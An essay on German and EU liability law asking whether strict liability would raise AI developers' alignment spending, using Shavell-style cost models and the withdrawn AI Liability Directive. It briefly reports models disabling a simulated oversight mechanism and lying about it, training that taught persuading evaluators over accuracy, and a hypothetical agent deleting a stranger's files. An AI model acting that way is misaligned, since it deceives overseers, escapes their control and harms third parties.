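# Danger-based strict liability in civil-law systems as an incentive for AI alignment investment

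## Three grounds of liability, and what alignment investment is

Danger-based liability (*Gefährdungshaftung* in German law) is the duty to pay for harm that comes from running a lawful but dangerous thing, even when nobody was careless and nothing was badly made. It applies to keepers of cars and to operators of railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed extending it to high-risk artificial intelligence, and in 2022 the German Jurists' Conference (Deutscher Juristentag), a large assembly of lawyers that debates law reform, called for something similar. Most of that debate concerns whether victims would otherwise go without compensation. A separate question is whether such a rule would make the companies that build AI models spend more on alignment, the work of making a model's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend.

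Danger-based liability for AI in general is still only a proposal in the EU, but stricter liability for defective software has been adopted. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), hereafter the revised Directive, counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

### Liability outside contract

Non-contractual liability, which English lawyers call tort, determines when someone must pay for harm to a person with whom they have no agreement, as when a cyclist hits a pedestrian. Firms that sign a contract can settle in advance who bears which loss and set the price accordingly, but the cyclist and the pedestrian have no such arrangement. This kind of liability matters for AI because the person a model harms is often neither the developer's customer nor the user.

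Most of continental Europe belongs to the civil-law tradition, in which the legislature sets out the basic rules in a code and adds statutes for particular subjects. Germany's general rules are in the *German Civil Code*, in force since 1 January 1900, while the car keeper's liability is in the Road Traffic Act. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, tort law grew mainly out of court decisions. The difference is one of degree. *Strict Liability in the Principles of European Tort Law* (Oertel, 2024) finds that strict liability for road accidents rests on judge-made law in Luxembourg, a civil-law country, and that strict liability for aircraft rests on an Act of Parliament in England. In Germany, however, only the legislature may create a new case of danger-based liability, according to *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“,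 2023), a report by a working group of the German states' justice ministries. A German court therefore cannot extend the car keeper's liability to AI systems by analogy.

Civil-law and common-law courts also differ in how much they award. Civil-law damages are meant to compensate. In a teaching case from *The structure of liability under § 823 (1) BGB* (Rüfner, 2014), a speeding driver injures a self-employed lawyer, who cannot work for six weeks and sues for €8,000 in lost profits and €10,000 for suffering. The driver owes at most €18,000. An American court can add punitive damages when the conduct was bad enough. Continental courts generally do not, although courts in Italy, France and Spain have been willing to enforce proportionate foreign punitive awards. A developer that loses a case under civil law therefore pays no more than the harm in that case, and these payments do not make up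 for harm in cases that never reach a court.

European liability law aims to prevent harm, but usually as a secondary goal. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules drafted by legal scholars, make compensation the primary aim of damages and prevention a further one. An economic critique, also titled *The Principles of European Tort Law*, found that several of the model rules do not fit the preventive aim, including the narrow rule on abnormally dangerous activities. Anyone who hopes to steer AI developers through liability is therefore relying on rules drafted mainly to compensate for harm.

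### Fault, danger and defect

Suppose a cyclist looks down at a phone and rides into a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The cyclist's liability is based on fault, here negligence. Under section 823(1) of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, a person who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must pay for the resulting damage. Rüfner splits a claim into its elements: an injury to one of those interests, an act by the defendant, a causal link between the two, unlawfulness, fault, damage, and a causal link from the injury to the damage. Fault will usually be the hardest element for the pedestrian to prove. If the cyclist was watching the road and the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van, the claim fails. Some German statutes ease this burden by presuming fault until the defendant disproves it, for example when the defendant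 was driving a car.

If we replace the bicycle with a car whose tyre bursts, the keeper must pay under German law, with narrow exceptions. This holds even if the driver reacted as well as anyone could and the keeper had the car serviced the week before. The pedestrian must prove the injury, its link to the operation of the car, and who the keeper is, but not that anyone was careless. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ gives the usual reasons for such a harsh rule: the keeper creates and controls a special danger and benefits from it, while the people exposed to it cannot avoid it.

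Most European countries apply strict liability to cars, Oertel reports, but English and Irish law still require fault. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because English judges have set the standard of care so high that few drivers escape liability. In 1971, for example, the Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a skilled and experienced driver. Strict traffic rules mostly exclude bicycles, except in Italy and Portugal, so liability for the same injury can depend on whether the vehicle had an engine.

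The third ground is defect. If a kettle explodes and scalds its owner, the owner need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the kettle was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. Under the revised Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as an explosion in ordinary use, so the kettle's defect is among the easiest to prove.

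Lawyers often class both product liability and a car keeper's liability as strict, but only product liability requires a defect. Zech (2020), in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, notes that product liability does not require fault but is still liability for a breach of duty. The court still measures the product against a standard. If a kettle without a defect scalds a child who pulls on the cord, the manufacturer owes nothing, whereas the keeper of a car without a defect must still pay if it injures someone. According to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, the maker of an autonomous system without a defect is not liable under German law for the harm the system causes, unless the maker was at fault in some other way.

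| Ground | Who pays in the example | What the victim must prove, besides damage and causation | The matching question about an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The cyclist | Intent or too little care | Did the developer or operator omit a precaution that a careful one would have taken? |
| Danger | The car's keeper | That the defendant ran the car | Did the defendant run the model? (Only where a danger-based rule covers AI.) |
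| Defect | The kettle's manufacturer | That the kettle was less safe than people may expect or the law requires | Was the model less safe than people may expect or the law requires? |

The grounds also differ in who is liable. Defect liability falls first on the maker. Danger-based liability has traditionally fallen on the operator, who runs the thing and controls its use. A car's operator is its keeper, who is seldom its manufacturer. This is awkward for alignment because the developer trains the model. Zech answers that contracts pass the incentive on to the maker, since an operator who must pay for accidents will want a safer product or a lower price. How well that works depends on the market, and a small firm that rents access to a large developer's model may have little bargaining power.

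### Harm that nobody instructed

Alignment concerns harm that no person directed an AI model to cause, unlike the harm from a phishing email that a fraudster asks a chatbot to write. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society.

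They describe two ways this happens. In the first, the training score is an imperfect stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, but the answers weren't right more often. In the second, the score rewards the right behavior, but the model learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate well, but it had learned to reach a place instead of fetching the coin.

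Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with little human direction, to free up storage on a shared server. In training, every deletion that drew no complaint counted as a success. The agent deletes a stranger's family photographs. The user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer never wrote a command to delete other people's files. Under the fault rule, the stranger has to find earlier carelessness in the training, testing or supervision, and there may not have been any. As Zech describes it, a programmer of a learning system no longer has to think through every state it can reach, and for the same reason has less influence over what it does.

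### Alignment investment and its substitutes

Alignment investment is spending on the model's own goals and conduct. It includes research into why training goes wrong, better ways for people to judge a model's work, and pre-release tests for unwanted goals. It also includes delaying a model's release because those tests came out badly.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish technical safeguards that make the model itself safer from those that monitor and control it in use. The first group is close to alignment but broader. For instance, removing virology papers from the training data makes a model less able to help with a biological weapon but does not change its goals. Some methods in this group also do not reliably improve alignment. Training on human approval is the main technique for making models helpful and harmless, but too much of it can make them flattering or deceptive. Some methods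 fit both groups, such as tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, which help researchers correct the model and help operators detect misbehavior.

A developer that wants to lower its liability costs has plenty of other things to buy.

- **Output filters** check what goes into and comes out of a model and block what looks harmful. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidents and misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.
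- **Access limits** restrict what the model can touch. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete the photographs, whatever it has learned. It also cannot do the job of someone who needs files deleted.
- **Warnings and instructions** tell users what the model is unfit for. Under the revised Directive a product's presentation and instructions count when a court decides how much safety people could expect, so a warning may turn what would have been a defect into a known limitation.
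- **Contract terms** can move the cost to a business customer. They cannot take away the injured person's own claim under the Directive.
- **Lawyers** can contest causation, or settle early and quietly.

Filters and access limits prevent real harm, and if the only aim were fewer injuries next year, it would hardly matter whether a developer chose them or better training. But these outside controls depend on the model not working against them. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models, told to put a goal above all else, disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. A filter bought in place of alignment may therefore work well against ordinary mistakes but fail in the cases with the largest losses. Contract terms and legal defence mostly change who pays and leave the model unchanged.

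### From harm to budget

Developers are already liable for negligence, so the useful comparison is between what they would spend under that rule and what they would spend under a stricter one. For a harm to reach the alignment budget at all, several things have to hold in turn:

1. **Legal ground.** Fault, danger or defect has to make the developer liable for this kind of event, directly or through an operator that passes the cost on.
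2. **Compensable loss.** The law has to recognise the loss. In another of Rüfner's cases, a firm relies on a bank's favourable letter about a customer and loses more than €17,000 when the customer becomes insolvent. No one was hurt and nothing was broken, so this is pure economic loss, which section 823(1) does not cover.
3. **Proof of causation.** The victim has to trace the loss to the defendant's model. All three grounds require it, danger-based liability included, and Zech expects it to become harder as systems exchange data with one another.
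4. **Ability to pay.** A company whose assets are smaller than the damages it may owe is judgment-proof: it can lose only what it has.
5. **Insurance.** If an insurer pays, the developer feels the harm through its premium, and only to the extent that the premium depends on how safe its models are.
6. **The developer's response.** Whatever pressure is left can go into alignment, into any of the substitutes, or into releasing less.

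The first four links largely determine the developer's expected bill for future harm, and a weakness in any of them reduces it. The last two determine how that bill affects spending, where commercial pressure pushes in the opposite direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies which deploy AI may cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop.

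## How strict liability and negligence change what a developer spends

Economists compare liability rules by working out what each would lead a self-interested firm to do before any accident happens. The standard comparison is Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), in which strict liability means that whoever causes a harm pays for it. Danger-based liability comes close to this rule, but the paper's results apply to product liability only to the extent that courts find defects.

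### Choosing how much care to take

Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and H the harm if one happens. As x rises, p(x) falls, but by less and less. The cost to society is the spending plus the expected harm, x + p(x)H, and x* is the level of spending that minimizes it.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for its own care and for every accident it causes. Its private costs are therefore also x + p(x)H, and it chooses x* out of self-interest.

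Under negligence, the firm pays for an accident only if it spent less than the court's standard of due care. Suppose the court sets that standard at x*. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing, so it gains nothing by spending more. If it spends less, it pays for every accident, and its total costs are at least x* + p(x*)H, which is more than x*. So the firm again spends x*. Shavell (2005) credits this result to Brown (1973) in the survey *Liability for Accidents*.

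The two rules still differ in who bears the losses from accidents that happen even when everyone is careful: the firm under strict liability, the victims under negligence. A court has to measure the harm under either rule, but under negligence it also has to work out x* and find out what the firm did.

### An illustrative developer

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A developer is about to release an AI agent that might cause €100m of damage to strangers without anyone telling it to. The developer can choose among four levels of alignment spending.

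| Alignment spending | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0m | 10% | €10m | €10m |
| €2m | 6% | €6m | €8m |
| €5m | 4.5% | €4.5m | €9.5m |
| €10m | 4% | €4m | €14m |

The best choice is €2m, which removes €4m of expected harm. Going from €2m to €5m costs another €3m and removes only €1.5m.

Under strict liability, the developer bears the cost in the last column, so it spends €2m. Under negligence, suppose the court knows that a careful developer would have spent €2m and can check whether this one did. If the developer spends €2m, it pays no damages, whereas if it spends nothing, it faces €10m in expected damages, so it spends €2m under this rule too.

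Suppose the court cannot tell whether the developer did the alignment work, or does not know that a careful developer would have done it. It can check that the agent had an output filter, that the developer ran the usual tests and that the manual contained a warning. Under negligence, a developer that has done all this owes nothing, so spending another €2m on alignment would not lower its costs. It therefore spends nothing beyond the visible measures, the probability of harm stays at 10%, and strangers bear an expected loss of €10m. Under strict liability, the developer still spends the €2m, because its liability does not depend on the court assessing its care.

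### How widely to deploy

Shavell's main addition in 1980 was the activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity a firm or person does. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing for accidents, so they decide whether to take an extra trip only by how much they would enjoy it, even though every mile adds some risk for pedestrians. Competition pushes taxi fares down to cost, and under negligence that cost excludes the accidents that careful drivers still have, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected harm and demand falls.

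For an AI developer, the activity level is how many customers and tasks it lets the model serve, and whether it releases the model at all. Suppose the release in the example would earn €5m before safety spending and damages. Under negligence, the developer spends €2m on alignment, keeps €3m and releases the model. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay €6m in damages, so it would lose €3m and does not release. If the release's total value to society is €5m, the developer under negligence releases a product that costs society €3m more than it is worth. A court could make such releases less attractive by requiring more care than x*, and Shavell shows that the best negligence standard usually does this. But the remedy is imperfect, because the firm then spends too much on care.

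The weak point is the assumption that the €5m includes all the benefits of the release. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026), a Yale law professor's defence of negligence, argues that AI development benefits many people who never pay the developer. Strict liability charges the developer for the harm but gives it no credit for those benefits. If outsiders gained another €4m from the release, it would leave society €1m better off, but strict liability would block it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024), a leading case for strict liability, argues that grants, tax credits and prizes can reward such benefits more precisely than excusing developers from paying for harm, though this works only if someone funds them.

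In Shavell's model, each extra taxi trip needs its own care, but AI alignment work is closer to a fixed cost because the developer pays once and every deployment is safer. If the agent in the example goes into three markets with the same risk in each, the expected harm triples but the cost of alignment stays the same. The total costs become €30m, €20m, €18.5m and €22m, and the alignment spending that minimises total cost rises from €2m to €5m. A strictly liable developer would make that increase on its own, while a developer under a negligence rule would do so only if courts noticed that the old standard was now too low.

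The analysis so far assumes that victims' behaviour is fixed. If people can protect themselves, for example by keeping backups, full compensation weakens their reason to do so. Reducing or refusing awards to careless victims solves most of that problem. It does not correct how much victims expose themselves to the risk, and Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity.

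### The expected bill

So far the developer has paid for every harm in full. What it expects to pay in practice is

p × q × s × w × H,

where p is the probability of harm, q the chance that a claim succeeds if harm occurs, s the share of the loss that the law compensates, w the share of the award that the developer actually pays, and H the size of the harm. The product q × s × w is the fraction of the harm that comes back to the developer. Call it f.

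In the example, a strictly liable developer that spends nothing on alignment expects to pay €10f million. If it spends €2 million, its total expected cost is €(2 + 6f) million. This spending lowers its expected liability by €4f million, so it saves money only if f is greater than one half. If q, s and w are each 80%, f is 51% and the developer spends the money, though it barely gains by doing so. If each is 75%, f is 42% and it spends nothing, although the harm to victims is the same.

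The one-half threshold is specific to this example; in general, the threshold is the cost of a measure divided by the harm it prevents. A measure that prevented the same €4m of harm for €1m would need only f = 25%, while one that cost €3.5m would need 87.5%. Incomplete payment therefore first eliminates the measures that are most expensive relative to the harm they prevent, including some whose benefit to society well exceeds their cost. A real developer can also spend amounts between €0m and €2m, so its spending would probably shrink gradually instead of dropping to zero at a threshold.

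Negligence can give the developer a stronger incentive here if the court can observe the care it took. A developer that meets the standard owes nothing, so it compares €2m with 10f and spends the money whenever f is above one fifth. Ramakrishnan makes a related argument about harms larger than a developer's assets: under strict liability, extra care cannot reduce what a bankrupt firm loses, whereas under negligence it might let the firm avoid liability altogether. The advantage in the example disappears if the developer owes damages only for the four harms in ten that the €2m would have prevented. It then compares €2m with 4f, and the threshold is one half again. Because the victim also has to prove fault, q is usually lower under negligence, which also weakens the incentive.

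### Research that courts cannot see

Shavell's 2005 survey uses how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror as an example of care that a court cannot observe. A court cannot include such care in the negligence standard, so only strict liability gives drivers an incentive to take it. The same applies to care that a court can observe but cannot evaluate. Alignment research is mostly of this kind. Litigation might well uncover what a developer spent on it, but an expert would struggle to say whether another year's work would have removed the fault that caused the harm.

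*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Weil infers that reasonable care requires only well-established safety practices, so only strict liability gives a developer a financial reason to look for new ones. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he adds that under liability the government does not need to know which precautions work, because developers, who have most of the expertise, have to find out.

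Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless, whether or not any known precaution would have helped. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by marketing a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On this view, a developer that says nobody could have predicted the harm gives the court a reason to think the model should not have been released. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had used that defence against a claim about a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour. The defendants instead said they had taken reasonable precautions.

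These are American authorities, and German fault doctrine may differ. If Ramakrishnan is right, though, negligence gives developers some reward for research, because research can make a model safe enough to release. That reward ends once a court would accept the release. If a court tolerates a 10% risk, the developer in the example has no reason under negligence to reduce it to 6%. So strict liability probably adds little incentive to prevent failures that any jury would condemn, and more to reduce risks that courts accept because the software is useful.

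Strict liability may also discourage testing models for dangerous tendencies, which is itself part of alignment investment. A test that reveals such a tendency gives future claimants evidence that the model caused their loss. Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence a developer must weigh this risk against the risk of looking careless if it doesn't test, but that under strict liability it need not. The argument is not decisive, because a strictly liable developer also wants to find faults before they cost it money. Avoiding tests benefits the developer mainly where victims would be unlikely to prove causation without the test results, which may be common with AI.

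### Lasting benefits and mistaken estimates

The example covers a single period, but research can improve models for years. If the €2m lowered the probability of harm by the same four points in each of three years, it would prevent €12m of expected harm, and the threshold for f would fall from one half to one sixth (ignoring interest). A developer that expects to stay in business therefore has more reason to invest than the table shows. However, rivals may copy the results. *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change* (Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram, 2008) found that a well-set negligence standard can be less sensitive to such spillovers than strict liability.

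Theoretical models have not settled which rule produces more safety research. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a monopolist that develops self-driving cars and chooses how much to invest in safety, when to launch and what to charge. In the model, which is calibrated to the American car market, stricter liability makes the cars safer in the long run but reduces early safety investment and slows adoption. Negligence-based liability encourages early investment without lowering long-run safety. By contrast, *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) finds that strict liability leads to more efficient research spending than negligence when human-driven and self-driving cars share the road.

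A developer may also be wrong about p. Suppose the one in the example believes that every probability in the table is a third of its true value. It then expects the €2m to prevent only about €1.3m of harm, so it spends nothing, even if it is certain to pay all damages. A visible negligence standard would still work, because the developer would spend €2m to avoid an expected €3.3m in damages. Strict liability thus relies more on the developer's judgement, which is an advantage when developers know more than courts but a drawback if they are too optimistic. To address this, Weil proposes compulsory insurance on the podcast, which would bring in an insurer with its own reasons to be cautious.

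### Liability along the supply chain

Many AI products pass through several firms before they reach anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's framework to such supply chains and warns that any firm not exposed to liability will tend to invest too little in prevention. But because these firms trade with one another, a developer may bear some of the cost of accidents through its prices. Tsoy (2026) examines how much of that cost reaches the developer in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*.

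In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before deciding how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit sold, before the fee, is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

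Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses, and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's task, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows. The part of the cost that safety training can reduce is b, and the part that would remain with a perfectly trained model is a.

In the basic version, only the firms bear the costs of accidents. The provider still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. But it gets only part of the gain, so it may invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit.

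An appendix makes the provider liable as well. New liability adds an amount Δb that safety training can reduce and an amount Δa that it cannot. Total safety investment then moves in the same direction as

(1 − a − Δa − i) × (b + Δb),

where i is the cost of running the model and 1 is the highest price any buyer would pay. The second bracket is the direct effect: accidents cost more, so preventing them is worth more. The first bracket works the other way. Liability that training cannot reduce cuts profits and sales, and each improvement in safety then pays back less.

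In an invented example, a + i is 0.5 and b is 0.02, so the product starts at 0.010. New liability adds 0.01 to b. If it also adds 0.05 to a, the product rises to 0.0135 and safety investment goes up. If it adds 0.20 to a instead, the product falls to 0.009 and investment goes down. The effect of provider liability therefore depends on how much of the harm better training could prevent. Damages for harm that training could not prevent act like a tax on using the model. Weil argues for strict liability partly on the ground that research will find ways to prevent harms that nobody can prevent today. Tsoy's model cannot capture this because it holds the split between a and b fixed.

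In Tsoy's formulas, the provider's spending does not depend on b as long as the firms do some safety training of their own. More training by the provider then saves the firms the cost of doing it themselves, and that cost is the same however large the damages are. New liability raises total investment, but the whole increase comes from the firms. Liability changes the provider's spending only when the provider already does so much training that the firms add none. This is more likely for a provider with many customers, since all of them benefit from the same training. A large developer probably fits that description for general safety training, though less so for specialised uses.

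Safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same, however, if a legislature only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider. The provider then recovers its new costs through higher access fees. Zech's argument that contracts pass an operator's liability back to the maker describes the same mechanism in the other direction. In this model, a danger-based rule would increase safety spending only if it made someone pay for harm that victims now bear themselves, for instance because they cannot prove fault.

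Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that both sides of each negotiation know what accidents will cost. A small company that does not know how often an agent deletes the wrong files cannot bargain for a lower fee to cover the risk, so whether the victim can sue the company or the developer may matter more in practice than in Tsoy's model. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only frequent, smaller errors that fall at a predictable rate as a developer adds safety data. Spending on safety data is narrower than spending on research into why an AI model acquires the wrong goals.

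## Fault-based liability for AI harm in Germany and the EU

German law has no danger-based rule for AI in general, so people harmed by an AI model must usually rely on product liability or ordinary negligence law. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, notes that Germany has no AI statute of its own and that general tort law remains central. The European Commission proposed a directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A developer's gain from alignment spending under negligence law therefore depends mostly on how German courts define the care required.

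### The steps of a claim under section 823(1)

If an AI agent deletes a stranger's family photographs while freeing up storage, the stranger must first show harm to a protected interest, which would be straightforward for a physical injury. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code covers property, but under the Code a person can own only physical objects. Deleting the photographs from the stranger's own drive damages that drive, but if they were on someone else's server, it is doubtful whether the stranger has lost any property.

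The stranger must then show a breach of duty. The developer released the model long before the deletion, and releasing software is not unlawful in itself, so the claim depends on the care that a manufacturer owes to people whom its product endangers. Germany's highest civil court set out this duty in the Bundesgerichtshof's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009). A BMW driver said that two side airbags had gone off without a crash and injured an artery in his neck, which led to a stroke. The lower courts rejected the claim, but the Bundesgerichtshof sent it back for a new hearing and gave the following rules:

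- A manufacturer must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible at the time of sale. Industry custom is not the test, because a whole industry can lag behind.
- The measure must be ready for series production. A manufacturer need not adopt a safety design that exists only on the drawing board or is still in testing.
- The measure must also be reasonable, given the size of the danger and the measure's costs and benefits. A danger to life calls for more than a danger to property.
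- If no available measure removes the risk, the court weighs the risk against the product's benefits and asks whether the manufacturer may sell it at all.

Under the last rule, a German court can treat releasing a product as negligent even if nobody knew how to make it safer. Ramakrishnan's argument about American negligence law therefore has a counterpart in German law.

Once an injured third party has proved a breach, the fault requirement adds little to their burden, because German law measures negligence by an objective standard. The developer escapes liability if nobody could have recognised the danger when it released the AI model, but the Bundesgerichtshof reads this exception narrowly. BMW had recalled an earlier car model in 1999 because its airbags could go off by mistake, and it wrongly believed that it had since solved the problem. The court held that this belief was no excuse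 because BMW knew the general risk. An AI developer would have similar trouble calling misalignment unforeseeable, because researchers have published many examples of it.

Finally, the stranger must prove causation. German courts accept even rare consequences as caused by the defendant's conduct unless they lie outside all experience. In a case translated by the University of Texas School of Law, a typhus inoculation led to an infection that developed into a fatal tumour, and the Bundesgerichtshof did not consider this too remote. An AI agent's strange behaviour would probably not defeat a claim either. The stranger would find it harder to show that more careful training would have saved the photographs.

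### The fowl-pest case and duties after sale

In November 1963, a vet vaccinated the chickens on a farm against fowl pest. The disease broke out a few days later and killed more than 4,000 of them. Government laboratories found bacteria and active virus in bottles from the same batch of vaccine. The farmer had no contract with the manufacturer and no way to find out what had gone wrong in its plant.

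In *Hühnerpest* (1968), the Bundesgerichtshof ruled for a farmer whose chickens had died after vaccination, and reversed the burden of proof on fault. The farmer still had to prove that the vaccine was defective and that the defect had killed the chickens. The manufacturer then had to explain how the defect arose and show that it was not to blame. The court reasoned that a manufacturer organises and oversees its own production, whereas an outsider can hardly reconstruct what happened there. It refused to impose liability without fault, which it left to the legislature. According to *Tort Law*, a collection of case summaries from the University of Texas School of Law, the court extended the reversed burden to small businesses in 1991, after wedding guests caught salmonella at a restaurant.

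Training an AI model is at least as opaque to outsiders as bottling a vaccine, so the same reasoning should apply to developers. But the fowl-pest case reverses the burden of proof only after the claimant has proved a defect. A laboratory can compare a contaminated bottle with a clean one, but the agent that deleted the photographs may be exactly the model that the developer meant to release. The stranger would then have to prove that its design was defective. The airbag ruling applies the same objective standards to a product's safety as to the manufacturer's duty of care, so the stranger would in effect have to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, or that the developer should not have released the model.

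A manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. Schwenzer's *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers* traces the modern duty to monitor products to a 1981 ruling on the fungicide Benomyl, in which the Bundesgerichtshof required manufacturers to keep following science and technology in their field. If a danger emerges, the manufacturer must respond, even if no one could have recognised it at the time of sale.

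A manufacturer can respond to a danger without repairing the product. In 2008, the Bundesgerichtshof heard a case about nursing beds that could catch fire or trap patients. DGUV (2009), the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports that the manufacturer did not have to pay for refitting the beds. It had told the care insurance funds about the dangers and how to remove them, and the funds had their own legal duty to protect the patients.

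A developer that hosts its own model can see how the model behaves and change it for every customer at once, so a court might expect more of it than of a bed manufacturer. The duty gives developers a reason to look for misbehaviour after release and to stop it. They can retrain the model, but an output filter or a warning to business customers may also be enough.

### Breaches of the AI Act

Section 823(2) makes a person liable for culpably breaking a law that protects others. A claimant can rely on a public-law provision only if the provision is meant to protect them, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* (2025) explains. Section 823(2) also applied in the fowl-pest case, because Germany's Medicines Act prohibited the sale of harmful vaccines in order to protect people and animals. The Bundesgerichtshof therefore presumed fault from the breach. Section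 823(2) can even cover pure economic loss if the law that was broken aims to prevent it.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets safety duties for AI systems according to their risk, does not itself give victims a claim for damages. A German court would have to decide whether each duty in the Act protects individuals in the sense of section 823(2). The duties to manage the risks of high-risk systems and to allow human oversight are good candidates, because the Act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The duty to register a system with the authorities is a weaker candidate. The rules for high-risk systems are not due to apply until December 2027, according to *Personal Liability and a New Regulator* (2026).

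The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce what it calls systemic risks. These duties come closest to alignment, but they concern harm on a European scale, so a court may be reluctant to read them as protecting one person's photographs.

The Act can affect liability even where section 823(2) does not apply. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the Act's duties give courts a benchmark for fault under national law. A developer that ignores a required test will then look careless. This strengthens the incentive to comply with the Act, but does much less to encourage alignment work that the Act does not require.

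### Why an AI agent is not an employee

In LawEuro's English version, Section 831 applies to anyone who "uses another person to perform a task". If a removal firm's worker drops a piano on a passer-by, the law presumes that the firm was careless in choosing or supervising the worker. The firm can avoid liability by proving that it took proper care or that proper care would have made no difference.

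Section 831 of the German Civil Code concerns harm caused by another person, and an AI agent is not a person, even if it does the work of an employee. Schoppmann (2024) notes in *Die KI-Haftungsrichtlinie und das deutsche Recht* that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. Section 831 also requires the helper to have caused the damage unlawfully, which makes little sense for a system that has no legal duties.

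A court could try to apply the section by analogy, but the effect would be modest. The defendant would usually be the company that used the agent, not the developer, and it could defend itself by showing that it had chosen a well-tested model and supervised it properly. Victims would benefit from a reversed burden of proof, but liability would still depend on whether the company had exercised due care.

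### The failed AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* (2022), the proposed AI Liability Directive, was based on the view that existing fault rules were unsuited to AI. The Commission argued that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI systems could make it too difficult or expensive for victims to identify who was responsible and prove a claim. It also wanted more companies to use AI. In a 2020 survey of firms that planned to use AI but had not yet done so, 43% cited liability as an obstacle, making it the most common external one. The Commission also expected effective liability rules to give companies an economic reason to follow safety law.

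The proposal left the national fault rules in place and changed how victims could prove their claims. Suppose a high-risk AI system that manages a local power network cuts off a cold store, and the food inside spoils. As the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ sets out, the owner could have used two new tools:

- **Disclosure.** If the claim was plausible, a court could order the provider or the user of a high-risk system to hand over evidence, such as the records that the AI Act requires. The order had to be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed it, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care.
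- **A presumed causal link.** Once the owner had shown a relevant breach, or the court had presumed one, the court could presume that the breach had led to the system's output, here the decision to cut the power. The breach had to be reasonably likely to have influenced that output. The owner still had to prove that the power cut spoiled the food, and the defendant could rebut the presumption.

Schoppmann reports a fear that companies would use sham claimants to obtain their rivals' secrets. He replies that in Germany the loser pays the winner's legal costs, which discourages such lawsuits. Verfassungsblog criticizes the proposal for doing too little, since it left fault, duties of care and foreseeability undefined and relied on vague thresholds. For systems that were not high-risk, for instance, the causal presumption applied only if proof was excessively difficult.

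The two tools would have made claims against careless developers more likely to succeed, and so increased the damages those developers could expect to pay. The owner of the cold store would still have received nothing if the power system's developer had taken every precaution the law required.

The proposal made slow progress. In July 2024, the Commission sent Parliament and the Council an updated version that matched the final AI Act and increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. On 21 January 2025, Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, presented a timetable for adopting the directive by February 2026. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports that a six-week consultation opened on 3 February. Eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal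 for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement".

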